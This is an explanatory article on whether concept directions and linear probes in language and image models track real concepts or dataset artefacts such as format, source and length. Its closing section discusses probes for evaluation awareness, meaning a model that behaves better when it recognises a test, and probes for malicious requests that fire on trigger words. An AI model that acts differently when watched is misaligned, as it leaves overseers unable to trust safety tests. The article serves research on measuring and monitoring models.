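# Do concept directions in neural networks track concepts or dataset labels?

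## How differences in activations are turned into concept directions

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Some look for concepts by testing whether a language model's internal state differs consistently when a sentence is polite, or false, or in French. A common method is to run the network on examples that have the concept and examples that lack it, subtract one set of internal states from the other, and treat the difference as the network's representation of the concept. This difference is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, called a concept direction, concept vector or concept activation vector. Researchers use these vectors to monitor models and to change their output.

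Many methods identify a concept with a difference between a network's internal states, whether across inputs, prompts or stages of training. They have no established name, but can be described as "representation-change methods". *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of work on image networks, dates the shift to vectors to 2018, when two groups began to associate vectors with named visual concepts. Earlier work had mostly matched concepts with single units of a network.

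Politeness is a convenient running example because it has a widely used dataset. For *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (2013), Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues collected over 10,000 requests that Wikipedia editors and users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had made to each other. Five annotators rated each request on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite", and the researchers put the ratings on a common scale and averaged them. For their classification experiments, they labelled the top quarter of requests polite and the bottom quarter impolite, and left out the middle half, on which annotators seldom agreed. On Wikipedia, all five annotators agreed on whether a request was polite or impolite for 62% of the bottom quarter, but for only 8% and 3% of the two middle quarters. *Studying Politeness across Cultures Using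 English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo* (2020) used the same quarters but labelled the bottom one "rude".

A label is the category that a dataset assigns to an example. In this data, a request is labeled "rude" if its average slider rating was in the lowest quarter. That property probably overlaps a good deal with rudeness but isn't the same.

### Activations and layers

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind current chat assistants, each layer computes two updates and adds them to what is already there. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's list on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from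 the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step, with some rescaling left out, as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the state after the attention update. The running total is the residual stream.

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input token. A sentence of twelve tokens has twelve lists at every layer, so the researcher has to pick one token's list, often the last, or average all twelve. Researchers look for a concept such as politeness in a direction, which is a weighted combination of all the numbers in the list, mainly because individual numbers often respond to several unrelated things at once.

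### Computing a direction and scoring with it

In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) divide the procedure into constructing inputs, collecting activations and calculating a direction from them. To find a direction for politeness, for example, a researcher runs the model on polite and rude requests and records an activation for each, say at the last token in layer 15. Researchers commonly do this at every layer, and some then keep the layer whose direction works best.

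The simplest calculation is the difference in means, the average activation on the positive examples minus the average on the negative ones:

$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+} h(x_i^+) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} h(x_j^-)$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two polite requests have activations (5, 1) and (3, 3), which average to (4, 2). Two rude ones have (1, 0) and (1, 2), which average to (1, 1). Subtracting the rude average from the polite one gives the direction $v$ = (3, 1).

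To score a new input, the researcher projects its activation onto the direction, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products:

$$s(x) = h(x)\cdot v$$

This is the projection score. Some authors divide it by the length of $v$, which rescales the scores without changing their order. In the example, the polite requests score 16 and 12, and the rude ones score 3 and 5. A new request with activation (3, 2) scores 11, which is closer to the polite average of 14 than to the rude average of 4.

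A linear probe reaches a direction by a different route. It is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on activations to predict the label, most often by logistic regression:

$$P(\text{polite}\mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and offset $b$ to make the training labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The weight vector $w$ then serves as the concept direction.

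The two calculations can give quite different answers from the same data. The difference in means ignores variation within each class, whereas the probe puts less weight on numbers that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the class. In the textbook case, where both classes have the same bell-shaped spread with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the ideal probe weights are $w = \Sigma^{-1}v$. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the two vectors are also different kinds of object. A difference in means is a displacement between two points in activation space, while a probe's weight vector is a rule for computing a number from an activation. Multiplying the first number in every activation by ten would make the first entry of the displacement ten times larger, but the matching probe weight would have to shrink to a tenth to give the same readings.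 Code stores both vectors as lists of the same length, so it is easy to swap one for the other without noticing.

Some authors instead use principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the differences between paired examples vary most. Wehner and colleagues point out that this line does not necessarily separate polite examples from rude ones.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of how well the scores separate the labels. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If we add a third polite request with activation (1, 1) to the toy data and keep the direction fixed, its score is 4. The polite scores are then 16, 12 and 4 and the rude scores are 3 and 5, which makes six polite–rude pairs. The polite request scores higher in every pair except 4 against 5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or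 about 0.83. A value of 1 means that every positive example outranks every negative one, 0.5 is chance level, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. The AUROC depends only on how examples with one label rank against examples with the other, so it would still be 0.83 if the top polite score were 160 instead of 16, or if the polite requests' scores were swapped with one another.

### Prompt pairs, steering and training stages

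Instead of using existing labelled text, a researcher can put an instruction to be polite before a question, then replace it with an instruction to be rude, and subtract the two activations. Wehner and colleagues generally prefer such contrastive pairs to unrelated examples because only the instruction changes. Averaging the differences over many pairs gives exactly the difference in means. However, the pairing controls only the input, so a model told to be rude may also write shorter replies.

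In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) built an "impolite" direction in a similar way for OLMo-3, an open language model with seven billion parameters. Impoliteness was one of four traits they studied. They paired prompts that elicit the trait with prompts that suppress it, and generated 100 texts per trait from 20 prompts in 5 phrasings. A second language model graded each text from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers kept the texts that passed on both grades, averaged the activations over the generated tokens, and took the difference in means. The labels in this procedure come from the prompt and the grading model rather than from human annotators.

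The same group then used the direction for steering, that is, adding a direction to the activations during a run to change the output:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. If adding the impolite direction makes replies ruder, the direction has some causal effect on rudeness in the output, which a score alone cannot establish. The later discussion of causal tests covers what else steering can establish.

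Training supplies another kind of difference. A researcher can feed the same inputs to one model before and after further training (for instance, on courteous customer-service replies) and average the change:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h_{\text{after}}(x_i) - h_{\text{before}}(x_i)\right]$$

The direction $d$ includes everything the training changed, not just politeness, because "before" and "after" now serve as the labels. Searching such differences for newly learned features is also difficult because, according to Barez and colleagues, training can rotate the direction of a feature the model already had, making it look new.

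Another method is to compute a direction separately at each stage and compare the results. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this across 17 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in its initial training. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of that training. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final counterparts (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), yet early directions could still steer the finished chat model. So two rather different vectors can both count as the direction of one trait, at least when judged by steering.

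### The linear representation hypothesis

These methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. On this view, moving an activation along the direction changes the model's behaviour with respect to the concept, and the projection score measures how strongly the concept is present. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) says the score should rise or fall steadily with the presence of the property. This is a stricter requirement than a high AUROC between two labels, because it also covers the order of examples within each label.

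The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent all their features as directions, and the weak version is that they represent some of them that way. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect counterexamples to the strong version, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version has plenty of support, but they consider it nearly unfalsifiable, because finding a feature that isn't represented as a direction doesn't contradict it. They propose that any claim of linearity should name the model, layer, feature and dataset.

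A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the feature is defined. Researchers trained linear probes on a network that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. The low accuracy on the original labels would therefore have been poor evidence that the network lacked a linear representation of the board.

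### Three claims behind one number

Suppose a politeness direction reaches an AUROC of 0.95 on requests that were not used to compute it. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the probing literature, notes that researchers have interpreted good results like this in several ways. Three claims in particular need to be distinguished: that the direction separates this dataset's labels, that it tracks the concept, and that the model uses it.

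The number directly supports the claim about labels, for requests that were collected and labelled in the same way, but that finding can be modest. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only which words a request contained. It matched the Wikipedia labels 80% of the time, compared with 87% for a fresh set of human raters. Much of the labelling can therefore be predicted from vocabulary, which is not the same thing as politeness. In their data, requests with "please" in mid-sentence ("Could you please say more") scored well above average, while requests that opened with it ("Please do not remove warnings") scored below average. A direction that tracked only whether the word was present would separate many of the labels but get the requests that open with it wrong.

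Tracking the concept means that the score moves when politeness changes and stays put when something else does. Even a perfect AUROC does not establish this, as Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, demonstrates with a short argument. Let $T$ be 1 for a polite request and 0 for a rude one, and let $N$ be 1 if the request is long and 0 if it is short. Compare two scores:

$$s_1 = T \qquad\qquad s_2 = T + 0.5\,N$$

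Under $s_2$, polite requests score 1.5 or 1 and rude ones score 0.5 or 0. Every polite request still outranks every rude one, so both scores have an AUROC of 1. But lengthening a rude request without changing its tone raises $s_2$ by 0.5, half as much as making it polite would. To distinguish the two scores, one has to vary length while holding politeness fixed.

The claim about use concerns what the network does with the information in an activation, some of which may not be used by any later layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives a clear example from image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the activations that correspond to the objects, but replacing those parts with ones from another image did not affect the model's answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement changed the model's answers,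 although probes recovered little about the count there. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding from neuroscience. An object's category could be decoded across much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised what they saw.

Whether a direction tracks a concept is also a separate question from whether the model uses that direction, so evidence for one is not enough to establish the other. For example, the tone of a model's replies might depend on a direction that tracks courteous vocabulary rather than courtesy. Steering along that direction would change the replies, so the model would be using it, but it would still be a bad measure of politeness. Another direction might track politeness accurately at a layer where nothing further depends on it.

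As Klein observes, the usual evidence that a direction represents a concept is that it predicts labels on new examples. The experiments in the following sections test whether this success justifies concluding that the direction tracks the concept, or that the network uses the direction.

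## How features of the dataset enter a concept direction

Suppose the polite requests in a dataset tend to be longer than the rude ones. Length also changes a network's activations, so the difference in means between polite and rude requests reflects both politeness and length. Length is then a confounder, a property correlated with the concept in the data. We can use a small model to see how much of the direction comes from the confounder, and when that part is larger than the part that comes from the concept.

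### A model with one concept and one confounder

Let $c$ be +1 for a polite request and −1 for a rude one, and let $z$ be +1 for a long request and −1 for a short one. Assume that politeness moves the activation along a vector $u$ and that length moves it along a vector $w$:

$$h = c\,u + z\,w + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is noise that averages to zero whatever the label. Suppose $c$ agrees with the dataset's label with probability $q$, and $z$ agrees with it with probability $p$. Among requests labelled polite, $c$ is +1 with probability $q$ and −1 with probability $1-q$, so its average is $2q-1$. The average of $z$ is $2p-1$ by the same reasoning. Among requests labelled rude, both averages have the opposite sign. Subtracting gives

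$$v = 2(2q-1)\,u + 2(2p-1)\,w$$

The length term disappears only if $p = 0.5$, which means that length does not predict the label. The number of examples does not appear in the formula, so collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove the term. More data brings the estimate closer to $v$, which contains $w$.

Now suppose that the labels are wrong about politeness in 10% of cases but match length every time, so $q = 0.9$ and $p = 1$. The direction is $v = 1.6u + 2w$. If $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular and have length 1, the projection score, leaving out noise, is $1.6c + 2z$:

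| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 3.6 | −0.4 |
| Rude | 0.4 | −3.6 |

The score is positive exactly when the request is long, so its sign matches every label in the dataset, including the 10% that are wrong about politeness, and its AUROC against the labels is 1. But when politeness and length disagree, the score ranks the rude request above the polite one. A short polite request scores −0.4 and a long rude one scores +0.4.

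Correcting the labels would barely reveal the problem. Suppose half the requests carry each label and a researcher re-annotates all of them without error. The AUROC for politeness itself is still 0.99, because only 1% of polite–rude pairs combine a short polite request with a long rude one. The AUROC drops to 0.75 on new data in which half the polite requests and half the rude ones are long.

The ranking can also reverse when every label is right. Let $q = 1$, let length match the label 80% of the time, and let $w$ have twice the norm of $u$. The direction is then $2u + 1.2w$, so a short polite request scores $2 - 1.2 \times 4 = -2.8$ and a long rude one scores $+2.8$. The ranking depends on how strongly the network represents each property and how often the property matches the labels.

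Real activations may not add up this neatly. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested this in a language model by deliberately adding a confounder. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the benchmark's instructions into five topics. One dataset kept the natural mix of topics, and another of the same size drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. Each concept's direction was its average activation minus the mean of all the concepts' averages.

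With the skewed data, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction. (In the worked example above, the similarity between $v$ and $w$ is 0.78.) Steering with it scored 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines the concept's presence with fluency and relevance, down from 0.565 with the natural mix. When the researchers used the known topics to subtract only the topic component, the score rose to 0.583, which is good evidence that this component caused the loss.

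### Where labelling artefacts come from

A labelling artefact is a property other than the concept that predicts a dataset's labels because of how people collected or annotated the data.

The source of the examples is one feature of the dataset that affects a concept direction. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. In its training images, 99.76% of people labelled as wearing a necktie are also labelled male, compared with 42% of people overall, according to *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of concept directions in image models. A necktie direction from these images will include much of whatever distinguishes men from women. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports that "beard" and "necktie" get similar directions in CelebA for this reason, although the two concepts have little to do with each other.

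The format of the examples can also enter a concept direction. If the positive examples come from one collection and the negative ones from another, they probably also differ in layout, length and phrasing. The next section covers the extreme case, in which whole benchmarks serve as the labels. *False Sense of Security* (2025) concluded that probes for malicious requests mainly learned instructional patterns and trigger words rather than harmfulness.

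Many harmless questions contain trigger words, so it is easy to test whether a probe relies on them. Those probes raised false alarms on 40–80% of a set of benign prompts such as "How to kill a Python process". A newer study, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), found a smaller effect of the same kind. Its probes for harmful requests flagged 29–42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful. They clearly beat a classifier based on words alone on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, although much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set. These probes seem to have learned to detect some harmfulness as well as vocabulary. In datasets of true and false statements, probes can similarly pick up the likelihood of the answer, as the section on truth and lying describes.

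The choice of negative examples matters as much as the choice of positive ones. The Waterbirds dataset contains images of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and 95% of the training images pair a bird with its usual background. Zaigrajew and colleagues wanted a direction for the background, but when they drew negative examples at random, they got directions that tracked the bird instead. They fixed this by holding the bird constant, for example by comparing land birds on land with land birds on water. The background labels were correct by construction, so this looks like a real case of the $q = 1$ example above, in which the network represents the confounder more strongly than the concept.

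Annotation rules can also create artefacts, particularly when labels come from a model's own successes and failures. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models deciding whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it. On the contradiction items, nearly every success was an output of "contradiction" and nearly every failure an output of "entailment". The difference in means between successes and failures was therefore expected to capture a preference for one answer instead of better reasoning. Using principal component analysis instead did not help. The same problem will arise in any two-way task where a model's failures fall on one class.

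Finally, some labels are wrong. Zaigrajew and colleagues considered using MetaShift, a dataset that groups images by an object and what appears beside it, such as cats with a keyboard or a sink. They checked the cat and dog images by hand and repeatedly found ones that lacked the labeled animal, the accompanying object, or both. They dropped the dataset from the benchmark. They checked only those two animals and give examples rather than an error rate, so the finding does not show how common errors are in MetaShift as a whole.

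In the model, label errors that are unrelated to anything else in the data shorten the vector but do not change its direction. If annotators flip a fraction $e$ of the labels at random, in a dataset with equal numbers of each label, both $2q-1$ and $2p-1$ are multiplied by $1-2e$, so the mix of concept and confounder stays the same. Errors that follow a pattern can change the direction. In the worked example, every wrong label matched the request's length, so only the politeness term shrank. If annotators tend to mark curt requests as rude even when they are polite, curtness becomes a confounder.

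### Probes trained without the concept

How far can artefacts alone take a probe? Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this with ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and 148 object concepts such as car, dog and building. The images came from Broden, a collection with labelled objects and their outlines. For each concept, the procedure was as follows:

1. Train an ordinary logistic-regression probe on 50 images that contain the object, say a horse, and 50 that do not.
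2. Run the probe on more images without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
3. Train a second probe with these 50 false positives as the "horse" class and ordinary horse-free images as the other class.
4. Test both probes on the same held-out images, of which half contain a horse.

The second probe's training data contains no horses. Across the 148 concepts, such probes still averaged 74% accuracy on the real concept, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two directions for a concept had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62. Ordinary directions for different but related objects were less similar, such as those for sink and toilet, at 0.44.

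The accuracy figure is the more informative of the two because it shows that a probe can do nearly as well as usual without any example of its concept. An accuracy of 74%, or probably even 81%, is therefore poor evidence that a probe has found the concept. The concept may still contribute more than the remaining seven points to an ordinary probe's accuracy, since it can overlap with other features of the dataset that predict the label, and a probe with access to both may use either.

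The similarity of 0.62 needs more caution because the first probe selected the training images for the second, so some resemblance between them is expected. Some of what the false positives had in common may also not have been an artefact. For "car", the common features included roads and buildings, which are clearly not parts of a car, but for "dog" they pointed to features of living animals in general, which dogs do have.

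There is also evidence that the ordinary directions partly tracked their concepts. On images of dogs, a small move along the dog direction raised the network's output for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with close to 50% for most unrelated classes. These results fit a mixture like $1.6u + 2w$ better than a direction that misses the concept entirely.

### Measuring alignment with the concept

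Accuracy could not separate the two explanations, so Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues proposed other measures. For the first, hard accuracy, they replace the backgrounds of the test images with random images that do not contain the object, then measure accuracy. A horse probe that relies on pasture should fail on these images.

The second is a segmentation score. A linear probe's output is a sum of contributions from different places in the image, so one can calculate what share of the positive contributions comes from inside the object's outline. The researchers also tested a type of probe trained to match those outlines, and a version of it that gives a feature the same weight wherever it appears in the image.

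| Method | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Difference in means | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 |
| Outline-trained probe | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |
| Outline-trained probe, same weights everywhere | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |

The ordinary probe's accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, barely better than guessing, and the difference in means did slightly worse. Anyone choosing a method by its initial accuracy would have picked one of these two over the outline-trained probes, whose accuracy held up best.

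Some of the fall probably comes from the test itself, because an object pasted onto a random background is an odd image and the network may process it badly.

 Even the best method reached only 61%, which suggests that artefacts in the probes are not the whole explanation.

The third measure is robustness to changes that leave the concept in place, such as flipping the image, removing its colour or replacing the background. If $\Delta$ is the resulting change in the activation and $v$ has length 1, the score is

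$$R = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{|v\cdot\Delta|}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

This measure equals 1 when the change is perpendicular to the concept direction and so leaves the projection score unchanged. All the methods scored above 0.9, but this is weak evidence that their directions ignore the change, because in a space with thousands of dimensions almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to it. Comparing the methods is more useful. When the background changed, the difference in means scored 0.908, the ordinary probe 0.938 and the outline-trained probe 0.990, the same order as under hard accuracy.

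These measures suit objects that have an outline and a background. Politeness has neither, so a language researcher would need other ways to vary the confounder while holding the concept fixed.

### The same concept from two datasets

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues had already examined the choice of dataset in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022). They computed directions for the same 32 concepts from two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal, using a single scene-classification network. If a direction depended only on the network's concept, the two collections should have produced similar directions.

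ADE20k and Pascal produced very different directions for the same concept. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.1, and for "rock" it was slightly negative, even though the directions separated the labels well within their own datasets (mean AUROC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal). The researchers suspected that this was because the datasets contain different things. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Another method, which names single units of the network after the concepts that activate them, was just as sensitive to the choice of dataset. Of 123 units, 60 received very different names with the two datasets, including one that was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

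Chance can also make two directions differ. More data reduces this variation, but it doesn't remove a difference in how the datasets were built. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the variance caused by drawing random negative examples is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples.

The same distinction applies to language models. In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note that concept vectors vary with the probing dataset and the training process, and propose describing a concept by a distribution of vectors. They had GPT-4o write 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative texts for each concept, trained 1,000 probes on random subsets, and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the probes' weights. This should average out the quirks of individual subsets. But GPT-4o wrote all the texts, so if it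 wrote the positive ones in a recognisable style, the centre of the distribution would include that style too.

### Classifier weights and mean differences

The low similarity between ADE20k and Pascal may overstate how much a concept differs between the two datasets, because noise also affects classifier weights. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) explains why, and an activation with only two numbers is enough to show the effect.

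Suppose an activation has two numbers, and a concept adds 1 to the first and doesn't change the second. Each number has its own noise with variance 0.5, and shared noise, also with variance 0.5, adds the same amount to both. The difference in means between examples with and without the concept is (1, 0), which is the true concept direction. But the best classifier weights are proportional to (1, −0.5), because subtracting half the second number cancels some of the shared noise in the first. This lowers the variance of the score from 1 to 0.75 and leaves the gap between the classes unchanged. Anyone who read these weights as a concept direction would wrongly conclude that the concept lowers the second number.

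Pahde and colleagues tested this with concepts whose true effect they could measure. For example, they added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions and compared the activations for each image with and without the timestamp to measure the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, on three datasets, the difference in means was closer to the true direction than the classifier weights were, although the classifier weights separated the labels better.

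Their proof that noise drops out of the difference in means requires the noise to be independent of the label. A confounder breaks that condition. To see what each method then does, return to the model of politeness and length and add noise with variance 0.1 along both $u$ and $w$. A classifier fitted by least squares divides each term of the difference in means by the variance along it within a class. After rescaling, the results are:

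| Labels match politeness | Labels match length | Difference in means | Classifier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | $1.6u + 2w$ | $0.35u + 2w$ |
| 100% | 90% | $2u + 1.6w$ | $2u + 0.35w$ |

A classifier puts most of its weight on whichever property matches the labels more reliably. If the labels accurately mark politeness, that property is politeness, and the classifier's weights contain much less of a confounder such as length than the difference in means does. If the labels follow length more closely than politeness, the classifier is a worse choice than the difference in means.

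More data helps a classifier when the extra examples break the correlation between the concept and a confounder. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues varied the training set from 10 to 250 examples and found that ordinary probes, which are classifiers, kept improving while mean-difference directions did not. They attribute the difference to averaging. If a confounder appears in 99 of 100 positive examples, the one exception hardly moves the mean, but a classifier can adjust its boundary to get that example right.

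Later results have qualified the case for mean differences. Zaigrajew and colleagues computed directions for 39 CelebA attributes and measured each direction's highest cosine similarity with any other. In one of their networks, this averaged 0.82 for the difference in means and only 0.17 for a linear classifier (a support vector machine). The classifier also had the higher AUROC, 0.88 against 0.83. A similarity of 0.82 is very high for attributes as varied as hats, smiles and grey hair, though low similarity doesn't prove that each direction tracks its concept, since noise can also push weights apart. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that classifiers do better where concepts often occur together, and that mean differences do better on cleaner data.

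Other researchers have tried to remove the confounder after finding the directions. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* adjusts a set of directions with a penalty that pushes them towards being perpendicular. This requires labels for the confounder, and it could remove features that the two concepts really share. Xenos and colleagues avoid needing these labels by keeping only the parts of a direction along which the target concept's examples vary more than those of the other concepts. On their topic-skewed data, this reduced the similarity with the topic direction from 0.849 to 0.071, and the steering score was 0.543, close to the 0.583 they obtained with known topics. The method relies on the confounder also varying among the other concepts' examples, so a topic that appeared only with the target concept would remain in the direction.

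With accurate labels, probes can tolerate a fair amount of correlation between concepts. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated over 380,000 sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, and varied how often pairs of these properties, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. Probes on two small language models recovered the properties about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5, and then got worse. For two evenly split yes-or-no properties, a correlation of 0.5 means that they agree in 75% of examples. At a correlation of 1, no method can separate two concepts without further assumptions, but a couple of examples in which they differ make it possible in principle. In the worked example, the two concepts differ in one request in ten, but the dataset labels all of those requests by length.

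## When whole benchmarks serve as the labels

Suppose a researcher takes all the polite requests from Wikipedia and all the rude ones from Stack Exchange. The two sites differ in topic, layout and vocabulary, so a direction that tracks only the site will separate the labels perfectly. This is the case $p = 1$ in the model above, except that several confounders now match the label, not just length. Testing on fresh requests from the same two sites would not expose the problem, because site and label agree there too.

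Many datasets in language-model research have this structure, probably because benchmarks are large and ready-made, and giving every example in a benchmark the same label saves researchers from annotating examples one by one.

A prompt's source dataset is also easy to recognise from a model's activations. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets that researchers use to build detectors of malicious requests, and trained a linear classifier to identify each prompt's dataset. The classifier was right for 89% of prompts when given activations from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. It was right for 97% when given features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time.

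A probe could therefore nearly always identify which benchmark an example came from. Researchers have examined whether probes for evaluation awareness, reasoning and malicious requests actually rely on this information.

### Evaluation awareness and the format of benchmarks

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use (deployment). Safety tests become unreliable if a model behaves better when it recognises them. Researchers often look for this awareness by training a probe on benchmark questions, labelled "evaluation", and messages from chat logs, labelled "deployment". But benchmark questions, unlike most chat messages, tend to have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options.

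Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two properties with a crossed design, in which every combination of context and format occurs:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT messages that a language model rewrote as benchmark questions |
| Casual format | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogues | Opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats with ChatGPT |

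The standard probe saw only the usual contrast in training, benchmark questions against casual ShareGPT messages. The benchmark questions were originally longer, with a median of 248 characters against 113, so Devbunova sampled the messages to match their lengths, which left 1,076 of each. The paired probe trained on all four groups, with context as the label. Both were logistic-regression probes on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 24, they classified the following shares of each group as evaluation:

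| Probe | Benchmark questions | Casual evaluation | Casual deployment | Reformatted deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe follows format in every column, and the figures hardly change at the other layers. The probe seems to respond to layout rather than formality. When Devbunova had the chat messages rewritten in an academic tone but left them free-form, the probe classified about 0% of them as evaluation.

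It is less clear that the standard probe's answers are wrong. A user's question with four lettered options attached looks like a test question to a person too, and nothing in the prompt shows that it began as a chat message. The MuTual prompts are opening lines without the rest of the dialogue, so little marks them as part of a test, and Devbunova describes this group as an approximation. The labels in these two groups are based on where a prompt came from, which may not be what anyone means by evaluation awareness. The result still shows that a probe trained on the usual contrast can score almost perfectly by tracking format, so its accuracy on that contrast is no evidence that it tracks anything else.

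Devbunova concludes that the paired probe did learn the underlying concept, which is harder to accept because its test examples were a random 20% of the same four groups. Format no longer predicts the label in this data, but the source still does. Every MuTual line is labeled evaluation, and every ShareGPT message is labeled deployment, whether rewritten or not. The probe could have learned the style of MuTual's dialogues, along with whatever distinguishes human-written benchmark questions from those a language model made from chat messages. Length could also have helped, since the MuTual lines are shorter than the other groups. The 100% on MuTual lines is a little suspicious, since they contain so little that would indicate a test.

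Testing the paired probe on new sources, without retraining it, would help settle this. The test could use casual evaluation prompts from somewhere other than MuTual and benchmark-style prompts that real users wrote, such as homework questions pasted into a chat. A probe that had learned context should keep most of its accuracy on these prompts, whereas one that had learned the four sources would have to classify each prompt by the source it resembled.

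Devbunova ran a test close to this one on AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests that contributed nothing to the training data. Both probes classified 0% of the benchmarks' 920 prompts as evaluation. This would be expected if the probes detect which dataset a prompt came from, but the prompts are plain-language requests that a real user might send, so the model may not represent them as tests.

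Another way to avoid learning the source is to build the direction from matched prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs that share a task, style, length and topic and differ only in whether the wording suggests a test or a user asking for help. The researchers then evaluate the direction on four datasets not used to build it. A direction built this way cannot pick up the source of a prompt, though it can pick up explicit mentions of a test. Format may still help it separate the evaluation datasets, because one is a chat log (WildChat) and the other three are benchmarks.

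### Testing the same prompts on more models

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, followed up Devbunova's study by asking open models directly whether a prompt came from an evaluation. On ordinary chat transcripts, the best of 37 models reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human annotators. On Devbunova's crossed data, the best result was 0.622, and several models fell to chance or below. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova had probed, dropped from 0.644 to 0.491. It correctly classified more than 90% of the genuine benchmark questions but almost none of the reformatted chat messages.

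So the model's own answers depended on format much as the standard probe did. Perhaps its activations contain contextual information that doesn't affect its answers. Or the paired probe may have done well by recognising sources.

Some evidence for the second explanation comes from probes that Nayan and colleagues built on separate contrastive prompts and then tested on the crossed data. This was in effect a held-out-source test, since none of Devbunova's four groups contributed to the directions. Across ten Gemma models, the AUROC at the best layer was between 0.63 and 0.75. That range overstates the probes' performance, because the best layer was picked from 25 to 47 layers using the test data. Averaged over all layers, the AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.60. The paired probe was almost perfect on the same kinds of prompts, so much of its accuracy probably came from having seen the four sources.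 It is unclear how much, because the two studies probed different models and Nayan and colleagues used a difference in means instead of logistic regression.

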